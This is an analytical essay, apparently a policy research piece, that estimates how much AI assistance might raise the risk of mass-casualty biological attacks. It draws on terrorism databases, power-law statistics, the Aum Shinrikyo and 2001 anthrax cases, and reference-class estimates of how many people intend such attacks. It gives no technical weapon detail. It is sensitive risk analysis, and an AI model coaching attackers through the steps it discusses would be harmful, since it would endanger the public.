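Most terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe kill no one. According to Righetti's reading of the Global Terrorism Database, about 11% of roughly 3,000 attacks in the United States and about 25% of 21,500 in Europe killed at least one person. Gwern cites another database, covering more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, in which only 35% injured anyone.

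These percentages are a poor measure of how often lone attackers fail, because they mix individuals with groups and some of the attackers weren't trying to kill. A group that bombs an empty office at night, or phones in a warning first, may have done exactly what it intended. Righetti treats the figures as roughly a lower bound on terrorists' operational competence because some of the failures were technical, not caused by poor planning.

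The typical attack is also a poor guide to expected harm when a few attacks cause most of the deaths. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Even if every other attack in the American data had killed nobody, the average would be about one death per attack. Rees likewise argues that rare extreme events dominate biological risk in general.

Sceptics reasonably reply that an organisation carried out the September 11 attacks, and that no lone attacker is known to have killed a thousand people at once. An epidemic that killed a million would be about 5,000 times as deadly as the Daegu attack. The claim that lone attackers will account for most of the expected deaths depends on their succeeding with a kind of weapon none of them has used before, and killing far more people with it than they have with any other.

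Lone attackers have a poor record with technically demanding methods. Breivik spent months preparing the bomb he set off in Oslo, which killed eight people, but he killed the other 69 with guns. Righetti cites a study by Ackerman and Pinson which found that lone actors usually keep to simpler plots. Most also don't prepare for long. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti uses, judged from public reports how many months each of a small number of bomb plots and biological cases had taken. About half of the plotters had kept going for three months, and between 5% and 45% had kept going for a full year, depending on the set of cases.

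### Attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which records attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, provides more direct evidence. Righetti counts 581 attempts, and the attackers obtained the weapon in 263 of them (45%). Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%).

Individuals therefore look about half as effective as everyone taken together. But Righetti also gives totals for biological weapons, and subtracting one set of figures from another shows where the difference lies:

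| Who tried, and for what | Attempts | Weapon obtained | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, biological | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Others, biological | 82 | 16 | 20% |
| Individuals, chemical, radiological or nuclear | 34 | 11 | 32% |
| Others, chemical, radiological or nuclear | 417 | 226 | 54% |

Individuals did about as well as everyone else with biological weapons, but much worse with the other three kinds. Ten successes are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the figures provide no evidence that working alone is a particular handicap in biology, where the argument from numbers needs lone attackers to be most capable. The table does support the sceptics' claim that these attempts are rare, since only 48 recorded attempts by individuals involved biological weapons.

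A success rate of one in five may be too high. Righetti points out that databases probably record successes more reliably than failures, because successes are easier to see. He has the same doubt about a study by Seth Carus, which found that eight of 14 terrorists interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century acquired them.

More importantly, killing large numbers of people with a weapon takes much more than obtaining it. These counts don't show how much anyone obtained, or whether it would have worked. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Righetti notes that terrorists have never successfully attacked with a pathogen that could start an epidemic. Many of the skills needed for such an attack are hard to learn from written instructions, and the sceptics' case depends heavily on this remaining true.

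Righetti also looks at other difficult crimes, whose success rates varied widely. Of 32 listed plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War, only two injured or killed the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists succeeded. Presidents have exceptional protection, and writers about heists probably pick the ones that worked, so neither figure can easily be applied to a biological attack. The figures do suggest that careful criminals can be quite good at hard tasks when they have enough resources and a clear reward.

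### Attackers who reveal their plans

Many lone attackers tell somebody their plans beforehand, which gives the police a chance to stop them. Researchers call this leakage. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 Pittsburgh shooting, defines it as telling a third party, such as an online audience, about an intent to attack a target.

Most lone attackers let something slip beforehand, but only about a quarter reveal anything specific. Righetti collects three estimates of how common this leakage is. Hamm and Spaaij found some kind of leakage in 76% of cases. Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% of lone attackers had revealed specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues found that 21% had shared some details of the planned attack.

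Even a specific warning can come too late to be useful. The Pittsburgh attacker had posted a great deal online, but he avoided stating any violent intention until his last post, about one minute before he began shooting. Police also have to pick out the real threats from a very large number that are not. *The Base Rate Study* found that 7.8% of a general population sample of 2,108 people had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. At that rate, nearly four million people in a country with 50 million adults would have witnessed such a threat, and presumably almost none of those threats would have led to an attack.

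Some attackers are also much more likely to leak their plans than others. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, which covers the United States from 1966 to 2019, the odds of leaking were seven times as high for shooters who had previously attended counselling as for those who hadn't, and nearly four times as high for those with a history of suicidality. The ranges around both estimates are very wide, but the pattern fits the idea that leaking is often a cry for help. A patient planner who isn't looking for help may be less likely to give himself away, which is worrying because he is also the person most likely to finish a long technical project.

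Lone attackers have no accomplices to help or betray them, and they seem to stay free for longer than groups do. Righetti cites work by Smith and colleagues in which lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days (more than five years) after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for groups. It is unclear how much illegal activity the lone attackers engaged in for most of that time, and people who do very little are hard to catch. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that lone attackers nearly always get themselves arrested.

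### Forecasts of catastrophe

Sceptics can also point to alarming forecasts. In a survey published in 2005 by the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No such attack killed thousands of people in those five years.

I don't think the survey is good evidence for the sceptics. An event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time, so one outcome can't show that the experts were wrong. The category is also so broad that, read literally, the forecast came true when insurgents in Iraq used toxic chemicals in a series of bombings in 2007. The forecast didn't specify whether the attackers would be individuals or how many people they would kill.

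Rees's bet with Pinker is more relevant because it specified a million casualties. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), their joint article, sets out both sides. Pinker argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that far fewer also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He added that complex plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. He also thought that people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts their sense of the odds. Rees maintained that a single success would be too many. He most feared a deranged loner trained in biotechnology who thought there were too many humans and didn't care who became infected.

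The bet excluded natural pandemics, so after COVID-19 the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

According to an article by Matt Ridley in The Spectator, Rees and Pinker later agreed that Rees would win the bet if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, wrote shortly before the deadline that this almost certainly wouldn't happen, since most of the agencies had avoided taking a position. Pinker expected to win, even though he put the probability of a leak at 60%.

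The scientific argument has continued regardless of the bet. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group describe their June 2025 report, in which they found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

Neither explanation of the Wuhan outbreak involves an attacker, so Pinker was right about bioterror. Rees first wrote about these dangers in 2002. If the chance of a biological attack with a million casualties had been 10% a year, the world would have had only a 15% chance of getting through the 18 years to 2020 without one. At 1% a year, it would have had an 83% chance. The lack of such an attack is therefore decent evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but almost none against a risk of 1%. And a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths is still 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as for the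 thousand novices in the earlier example.

### Plots that nobody recorded

One objection to all of these counts is that they miss plots that failed early. Someone who gives up after two months leaves no trace, and police don't always publicise the plots they stop. Righetti notes that state and local police in the United States have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent.

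Far more people may intend attacks than public records show. For one toxin, Righetti finds about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, which would be over 30 times the public figure. Nobody outside government can check this impression, but even if it is several times too high, the public record misses most of the people involved.

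Hidden failures don't change how much harm lone attackers have done. Suppose the public record contains ten attempts, two of them successful, and another 290 attempts failed in secret. The true number of attempts would be 30 times higher, but the success rate would fall from 20% to under 1%, leaving the number of successes at two. Lone attackers would be more numerous but less competent than they appear from the public record. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss than a failed attempt, although the argument over COVID-19 shows that people can disagree for years about how an outbreak started.

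The hidden attempts matter much more for estimating how many successful attacks AI might add. If AI added five percentage points to everyone's chance of success, ten attempts would produce half an extra success on average, while 300 would produce 15. So the objection seriously weakens the claim that lone attackers are too few. It weakens the claim that they are too ineffective only to the extent that they failed because of problems AI could fix. Someone who gave up because the technical work was too hard might have finished with better advice, but someone whose brother called the police would still have been arrested.

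## The case that a few skilled or organised actors carry most of the risk

Even if AI helps thousands of people plan attacks, a few of them could account for most of the expected deaths, because attackers differ enormously in how many people they could kill. A hundred attackers who each kill ten people cause 1,000 deaths, while one group with a 1% chance of killing a million people causes 10,000 in expectation.

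This position depends on how many attackers of each kind there are likely to be, since enough weak attackers would in theory outweigh any skilled or organised group. Its supporters can point out that a few terrorist attacks cause a large share of terrorism deaths, and that the best-known biological attackers were a wealthy cult and, according to the FBI, a government scientist.

### Deaths concentrated in a few attacks

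Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. Their data included 9,101 deadly attacks, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the data. A distribution is called heavy-tailed when rare, very large events make up much of the total.

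The deaths roughly follow a power law, a curve on which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they become deadlier. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted one to 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the frequency of attacks with x deaths was proportional to x^(−2.4). The 2.4 is called the exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Adding up all the attacks with x or more deaths lowers it by one:

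**Share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (x/10)^(−1.4)**

Attacks with at least 100 deaths are therefore about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least ten, and attacks with at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. Deaths per attack rise only tenfold at each step, so each step contributes about 40% as many deaths as the one below it.

The same curve gives the share of deaths caused by the deadliest attacks. If the exponent is α, the deadliest fraction f of attacks causes a share equal to f^((α − 2)/(α − 1)). Clauset and Woodard put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.1 either way, which matters more the further out one looks:

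| Exponent | Deaths from the deadliest 10% of attacks | Deaths from the deadliest 1% | Deaths from attacks that kill over a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 2.4 | 52% | 27% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 46% | 22% | 0.3% |

The last column makes it hard to use these statistics to argue that catastrophic attacks dominate. If million-death attacks followed the same pattern as bombings and shootings, they would cause only about 1% of the expected deaths. They would dominate only if the exponent were below 2, because each tenfold step in attack size would then contribute more expected deaths than the one before.

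Some kinds of attack may have such an exponent. Clauset and Woodard found 1.93 for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. These were only 12% of the database, but their heavier tail more than made up for their rarity. For chemical and biological attacks, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.5, counting injuries as well as deaths. That estimate rests on 19 attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest of them was too high.

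### Who produces the largest attacks

A heavy-tailed distribution of deaths doesn't show which attackers carry out the deadliest attacks. Clauset and Woodard treat every attack as a draw from the same distribution, whoever carried it out. On that assumption, they estimated the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would be as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York. The chance was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. This favours the argument that many low-resource attackers drive the risk, since more attackers would mean more attacks. Clauset and Woodard also cite earlier work in which the power-law pattern did not seem to depend on an organisation's size, age or experience.

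A few capable attackers can account for most of the expected harm only if their attacks have a heavier tail, meaning a greater chance of extreme death tolls, than those of the many low-resource attackers. The deadliest attacks suggest that they do. After September 11, the largest attack in the database was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. The deadliest lone attack in the earlier table killed 192.

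Clauset and colleagues also offer a simple model of how heavy tails might arise. The longer attackers plan, the more people they could kill, but the more likely they are to give up or get caught first. If each extra month of planning doubles the potential deaths and 38% of plots survive the month, the resulting power law has an exponent of 2.4. If 50% survived, the exponent would be 2, and each tenfold range of attack size, such as 10 to 100 deaths or 100 to 1,000, would contribute equally to expected deaths. A modest increase in the share of plots that survive each month could therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of plots.

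Organised groups have the money and staff to keep a long project going, but they also have more people who could expose it. In the arrest figures described earlier, lone attackers stayed free much longer than groups. The model gives an advantage to whoever can sustain a plot, and that might be a patient individual.

The curve is also a poor guide to attacks far larger than any on record. A million deaths is more than 350 times the toll in New York, and even for an attack as deadly as New York's, the data don't show which curve is right. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2007 at 30–35% with a power law, but at 19% and 11% with two other curves that fit about as well.

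Other statisticians disputed the method's assumptions that attacks are independent and all come from one distribution, as Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial*. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from history alone. That objection applies especially to AI, because a technology that changed who could start an epidemic would break the historical pattern, even though Clauset and colleagues found that it had changed little in almost 40 years.

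### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had the members, money and technical training that a lone attacker usually lacks. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

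The cult's biological attacks still failed. It made repeated attempts between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed no one, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The cult had also been working on chemical weapons and came to rely on them. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000.

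*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult to find out what went wrong with its weapons programmes. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reproduces its main observations. The cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but also gave control to people badly placed to judge the work. The leaders did most of the key work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the right skills. Even the expectation of a police raid set the cult back. Bleek writes that it dismantled its weapons facilities after police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase.

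The cult also couldn't buy enough tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and find hard to write down. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for chemical weapons. The head of the biological programme had trained with viruses and, Bleek notes, lacked this practical knowledge of bacteria.

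Aum Shinrikyo's failure is strong evidence that a novice would have struggled to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might do better. If he is right, much of the danger could come from the rare group that is both rich and competent.

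However, Aum's subway attack killed fewer people than any of the lone attacks in the earlier table, most of which needed far less money and skill. The case therefore doesn't show that organised groups kill more people. Being organised did help Aum persist through years of failures and accidents, and Danzig and colleagues warn that a group's early failures may be a sign of later success.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

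In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax to US news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins sent the letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases and looked after the batch of spores that investigators identified as the source.

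No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. Investigators had earlier taken an interest in another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but cleared him. A National Research Council committee later reviewed the FBI's scientific work. The National Academies stated the committee's main finding in the title *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. According to UPI's *Report examines FBI anthrax investigation* (2011), the committee thought the genetic analysis "did not definitively demonstrate" that the spores came from Ivins's laboratory.

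The committee assessed only the science, so its finding doesn't clear Ivins. The Department of Justice also relied on evidence such as his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. But the case supports conclusions about lone scientists only if the attribution is right.

If Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, they illustrate the insider problem. An insider already has the training, the equipment and a legitimate reason to handle dangerous material, so most of the barriers that stop outsiders don't slow him down. Ivins would count as a skilled individual with a small budget, but he could use a government-funded laboratory. He would have carried out a biological attack that killed people by himself, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to do with thousands of members.

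Insiders are few, so they are easier to watch than a large population of novices. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, but very few people had ever had access to the batch of spores used. The investigation still took seven years.

The attack also shows that a person can have the ability to cause mass death without wanting to. Two of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to do. Investigators proposed that Ivins's motive was mainly personal, because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. An expert who wants to frighten people adds much less to expected deaths than one who wants to kill millions, although he can still do great damage in other ways. After the attack, about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and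 one mail centre stayed closed for more than three years.

Bleek counts Aum and the letters as the only two known attempts outside government to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. One came from an organised group and the other, if the FBI is right, from an expert with access. That fits the view that skilled and organised actors matter most, but two cases can't show whether novices rarely try or whether they try and give up before anyone notices. Neither attack killed nearly as many people as the argument requires.

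### Whom AI would help

The obvious reply is Amodei's argument that AI may make expertise widely available. In Righetti's figures for lone attackers, for example, people with laboratory doctorates account for most of the risk without AI, but only a minority of it once AI can coach people through the work.

The response is that AI would also help experts and groups. Whether novices catch up depends on how many of their weaknesses AI can fix. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single barrier blocks every attempt, but that the barriers have gaps in different places. An attacker has to get through every barrier.

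As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack has three steps. A novice has a 10% chance of succeeding at each, while an expert has an 80% chance at the first two and a 10% chance at the third.

| Case | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success | Expert's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.1% | 6.4% | 64 times |
| AI raises the third step to 50% | 0.5% | 32% | 64 times |
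| AI raises every weaker step to 50% | 12.5% | 32% | 2.6 times |

AI that helps with only one step makes both attackers five times more likely to succeed and leaves the expert's relative advantage unchanged. The gap closes only if AI helps with every step that novices find hard. Those steps include hands-on work, for which written advice may not be enough. Trials with untrained people are the best way to test whether it is. Access may be even harder for AI to provide, because a novice who learned more of what an insider knows still wouldn't work in the insider's laboratory.

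Groups like Aum might gain even more than lone novices. Aum had money, staff and persistence but lacked skill, and it couldn't recruit experts freely without risking its secrecy. With an AI adviser, such a group could get advice without letting more people into the plot. A lone novice with the same help would still have to find the money and do all the work. Better advice wouldn't necessarily help a group whose leader ignored it, as Asahara might have.

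Such groups are very rare, which limits how much they add to expected harm. If one appears every 30 years and AI gives it a 10% chance of killing a million people, that comes to about 3,300 expected deaths a year. If the thousand novices in the earlier example tried every year, they would cause more expected deaths than that at the higher of their two chances of success and fewer at the lower.

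## How many people want to cause mass death

If a billion people were able to attack, an intent rate of one in a million would produce the thousand novice attempts per year in the earlier example. If all eight billion people in the world were able, one in eight million would be enough. Whether real intent rates are anywhere near this is hard to know, because very few people could start an epidemic today and the rest have had little reason to try.

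The number also depends on what counts as intent. Righetti distinguishes people who tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would take real steps to build a pathogen. He counts someone as having intent only if they would put in at least a month of serious effort in a given year, since the work would take at least that long. Nobody can directly observe how many people meet this standard, so he estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of similar past events.

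### Rates from related crimes

The closest reference class is people who have sought biological weapons. In his main text, Righetti estimates a rate of about two cases per 200 million person-years (20 million people over ten years), or 0.01 per million people a year. But he describes the two cases as spread over 30 years. His 20 million science and engineering graduates would live through 600 million person-years in that time, which lowers the rate to about 0.003 per million people a year.

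In his appendix, he reaches 0.01 per million a year by a different method. Between 1993 and 2024, the database of terrorist attempts recorded 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years is about 0.01 per million graduates a year.

The figures for plots to assassinate US presidents contain a larger discrepancy. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million people a year, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025. The appendix appears to be right. Righetti counts 32 plots in total since the Second World War and assumes an average of 175 million American adults over that period, who would have produced 14 plots every year at the main text's rate. The error matters because the main text uses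 these plots as a stand-in for all attempts at epidemic terrorism, and rounds their rate up to 0.1.

The table uses the appendix's figures. Its last column shows how many attempts there would be each year if all eight billion people, including children, were able to attack and as likely to try as the people in that row.

| Reference class | Cases per million people a year | Attempts a year among eight billion |
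| --- | --- | --- |
| Holders of extreme beliefs, United States (a calculation) | 0.0005 | 4 |
| People who might have chosen an epidemic weapon, 1970–2024 | 0.002 | 18 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.0025 | 20 |
| Graduates who sought biological agents | 0.01 | 80 |
| Public mass shootings, United States | 0.015 | 120 |
| All mass shootings, United States | 0.08 | 670 |
| Serial killers, United States, early 2010s | 0.05 | 400 |
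| Serial killers, United States, 1980s | 0.3 | 2,700 |
| Airline pilots who crashed with passengers aboard | 0.3 | 2,700 |

The second row comes from Hadshar, who reviewed past cases and judged which attackers would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She estimated about 2.5 such cases over more than 50 years.

A rate of 0.01 per million people per year would mean 80 attempts a year if everyone were capable of causing mass death, but one attempt in a thousand years if only 100,000 people were. About 40 of the 80 attempts would still be under way after three months, and between 4 and 36 after a year, based on Hadshar's figures for how long plotters persist.

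Bostrom guessed that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million at any one time. His guess isn't directly comparable with these yearly rates, because most of those people might not act in any particular year. If 0.01 per million people tried each year and nobody tried twice, about 0.5 per million would have tried after 50 years, which is half the minimum he guessed. At the rate for extreme beliefs, the figure would be only 0.025 per million.

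Crimes against strangers are common enough to give fairly firm rates, but they are less similar to a biological attack. A mass shooting may take little preparation. The American rate is also four to six times that of the rest of the world, so the table's global figures for shootings are too high. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killings or pilot suicides. Taken literally, that would put the rate of epidemic terrorism below 0.0015 per million, a tenth of the rate for public mass shootings. His model uses higher rates, from 0.01 to 0.3 depending on training, partly because he suspects databases miss many attempts.

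### Airline pilots

Airline pilots already have the means to kill a hundred or more strangers in a few minutes. How often they have deliberately done so gives some idea of how often people would use a deadly technology if they had it.

*Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi 2016) searched medical and aviation records up to April 2015. It found six cases in which an airline pilot deliberately crashed with passengers aboard, although three were only probable. The crashes killed 572 people, including 150 on the Germanwings flight that a pilot flew into the French Alps in 2015.

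Righetti also counts six cases between 1970 and 2024, and estimates the number of airline pilots at 333,000. Over 54 years, that makes 18 million pilot-years, or one case per three million. But he applies a recent number of pilots to the whole period. If the average number was half as large, the rate would be one per 1.5 million pilot-years. Kenedi also regards the known cases as a minimum, because American investigators seem to record a crash as suicide only when the evidence is indisputable.

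The rate is a poor guide to how many people would spend months preparing to kill. A pilot can act during a brief crisis, but someone building a weapon has to stay intent on killing week after week. The pilots also may not have wanted mass death. None of the six crashed into a residential area, and some may have wanted to die and accepted that their passengers would die too. Kenedi's team left out political and religious terrorism, including the September 11 attacks.

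But there are some reasons to expect few such killings by pilots. They are screened for mental illness, and they usually have a colleague beside them. In five of the six cases, the pilot acted after their colleague had left the cockpit. In the sixth, on a Japan Air flight in 1982, the crew fought the captain for the controls and 147 people survived. More pilots might have tried if no colleague had been there to stop them.

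So the pilots are better evidence about people who would press a button to kill many others than about people who would build a weapon to do it. If a future technology made mass killing quick and easy, as in Bostrom's easy-nukes world, the pilots' rate would be more relevant than the rate for people who sought biological weapons, and it is about 30 times higher.

Righetti's model gives people with doctorates in laboratory biology an intent rate of 0.3 per million, close to the pilots' rate. That is ten times his rate for science and engineering graduates and 30 times his rate for everyone else. Some of the experts he interviewed thought biologists would be more aware of the option, and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. A project that takes three months with a 20% chance of success is more tempting than one that takes a year with a 1% chance.

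This conflicts with Amodei's view that trained people are less likely to have the motive. There is little evidence for either view. Righetti cites Ivins, a single suspect who probably didn't want to kill as many people as possible. The pilots show that training, screening and a good career don't eliminate the motive to kill, but they don't show that biologists have it more often than other people.

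If people try more often when they expect to succeed, an AI system that made an attack look achievable would increase the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. Righetti allows for this by doubling the intent rate of non-biologists in his AI scenario. Past attempts to obtain biological weapons all took place when the task looked very difficult, so rates based on them could be too low for a world in which it looked easy.

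### Why someone might want human extinction

Few terrorists seem to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. An epidemic could kill their own supporters. A lone attacker may have fewer allies to protect, but would still need a motive for killing so many people.

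The philosopher Émile Torres has collected examples of people with such reasons. Righetti draws three main groups from Torres's 2018 paper:

- Apocalyptic believers think that the world has to end so that something better can follow. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo expected to be the only survivors.
- Misanthropes hate humanity, or think that ending life would end suffering. One of Torres's examples claimed to email the US president every week, begging him to "push the button".
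- Radical environmentalists want industrial society to collapse or the population to shrink. Some have written that they would welcome new viruses that kill people.

Righetti adds a category for other motives, such as the personal ones that investigators attributed to Ivins. He treats only about three of Torres's 15 case studies as close matches for someone who would cause an epidemic. They are Kaczynski, Aum's Seiichi Endo, and Eric Harris, who wrote about hating humans and was one of the two attackers in the 1999 Columbine school shooting. Endo belonged to a large organisation, so only the other two would count as lone attackers.

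The misanthrope's emails illustrate how wide the gap between professed belief and action can be. Righetti tries to measure that gap by comparing the size of online communities devoted to misanthropy, deep ecology and the apocalypse with the size of mainstream ones. He estimates that about 450,000 Americans (plausible range 100,000 to a million) hold beliefs whose extreme version could justify causing an epidemic. Many of them may be joking, and most would never support violence.

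To estimate how many would act, he looks at other movements:

| People who told pollsters that extreme action could be justified | Estimated number | Acts a year | Share who act each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US supporters of jihadist violence | 185,000 | 29 people joined foreign groups | 1 in 6,300 |
| US supporters of far-right political murder | 450,000 | 20 attacks and plots | 1 in 22,000 |
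| UK supporters of property damage and riot for the environment | 455,000 | 549 criminal charges | 1 in 830 |

Killing is much rarer than these acts. The first group carried out fewer than two attacks a year in the United States. Righetti estimates that between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 6,000 extremists act violently each year. He then guesses that 10% to 50% of attempts by people with world-ending beliefs would involve a pandemic.

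In the middle case, about 27,000 of roughly 330,000 American believers are extremists, who make one attempt every ten years, the rate listed as 0.0005 per million in the first table. The 90% interval runs from about one attempt every seven months to one every 180 years. The step from violence to pandemics is a guess. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound because people also kill for reasons unrelated to these ideologies.

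Airline pilots show a similar gap between thought and action. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression and suicide among airline pilots, reports a survey in which 4.1% of pilots had thought within the past two weeks about harming themselves or being better off dead. That share is more than 100,000 times the yearly rate at which pilots crash airliners on purpose. Most people with such thoughts have no wish to hurt anyone else, so we would learn almost nothing about the number of potential mass killers by counting them.

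### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI now has a category, nihilistic violent extremists, that sounds much like the apocalyptic residual. It covers people who hate society at large and want to make it collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos and destruction. PolitiFact quotes Zacharias Pieri, an academic at the University of South Florida, as saying that such people need not have any clear objective, whereas other violent extremists often want to change a particular policy.

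In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a congressional committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of "nihilistic" extremism. *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (IANS, 2026) reports that such cases had risen by about 85% that year. For comparison, the FBI had about 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations of all kinds in September 2025, according to *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025).

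Among 250 million American adults, 1,474 cases would be about six per million, or 600 times the rate for people who sought biological weapons. But these cases are investigations, and many concern "764", an online network whose members befriend children and blackmail them into harming themselves. This abuse isn't evidence of a wish to kill millions, and the FBI warns that some participants want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging.

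The number of plots and attacks is much smaller. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, attributes 16 incidents, or 22% of the total, to subcultures of nihilistic violence. That is more than for any other identified motive, but only 0.06 per million adults. About half of all incidents had no clear motive, which suggests that counting followers of known ideologies misses many potential attackers.

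The growth in cases is also hard to interpret. If the total rose by 85% during 2026, it must have started the year at about 800. Yet *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, says that in December 2025 the FBI reported just over 350 investigations connected to 764 and other nihilistic groups. The two figures probably cover different sets of cases. The FBI has also created a dedicated unit for these networks, and more investigators tend to find more cases. In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein objects to the category itself, because terrorism normally means politically motivated violence and minors carry out much of the abuse.

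The rise is still concerning because a subculture that celebrates destruction could produce a few people who want it on a vast scale. There is little sign of that yet. At the same hearing, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the most serious threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons remained largely at the stage of intentions or early preparation, according to Report's *US intelligence says terrorist threats from Iran have increased* (2026).

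### Missing attempts and imitation

Recorded attempts almost certainly understate how many people want to cause mass death. Some specialists think the true number of would-be attackers with ricin, the toxin in the earlier comparison, is more than 30 times the publicly known number. If people seeking biological weapons are undercounted by the same factor, their rate would rise from 0.01 per million to about 0.3 per million, the same as the pilots' rate. That correction may be too large, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person, and someone who tries to obtain it may have only one victim in mind.

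Official counts, by contrast, can be too high. FBI director Kash Patel said that the bureau had stopped 715 terrorist plots in 2025, roughly ten times the number of plots and attacks in ISD's review. La Opinión's *FBI asegura que frustró 715 planes terroristas en EE.UU. durante un año* (2026) notes that the FBI published neither a list of cases nor its criteria for a plot. The bureau's Detroit office alone reported disrupting more than 200 specific and urgent threats that year, but only two plots inspired by the Islamic State. Counting every threat as an attempt would greatly exaggerate the number of people prepared to carry out an attack.

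Any fixed rate of people who want to cause mass death is misleading, because people imitate one another. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and the number of American serial killers fell more than sixfold between the 1980s and the early 2010s. Pilots also imitate others. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that a fatal crash in the United States was 3.7 times as likely to be a pilot's suicide in the year after September 11 as before. By the third year, the rate was almost back to normal. The study covered only 14 suicides, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

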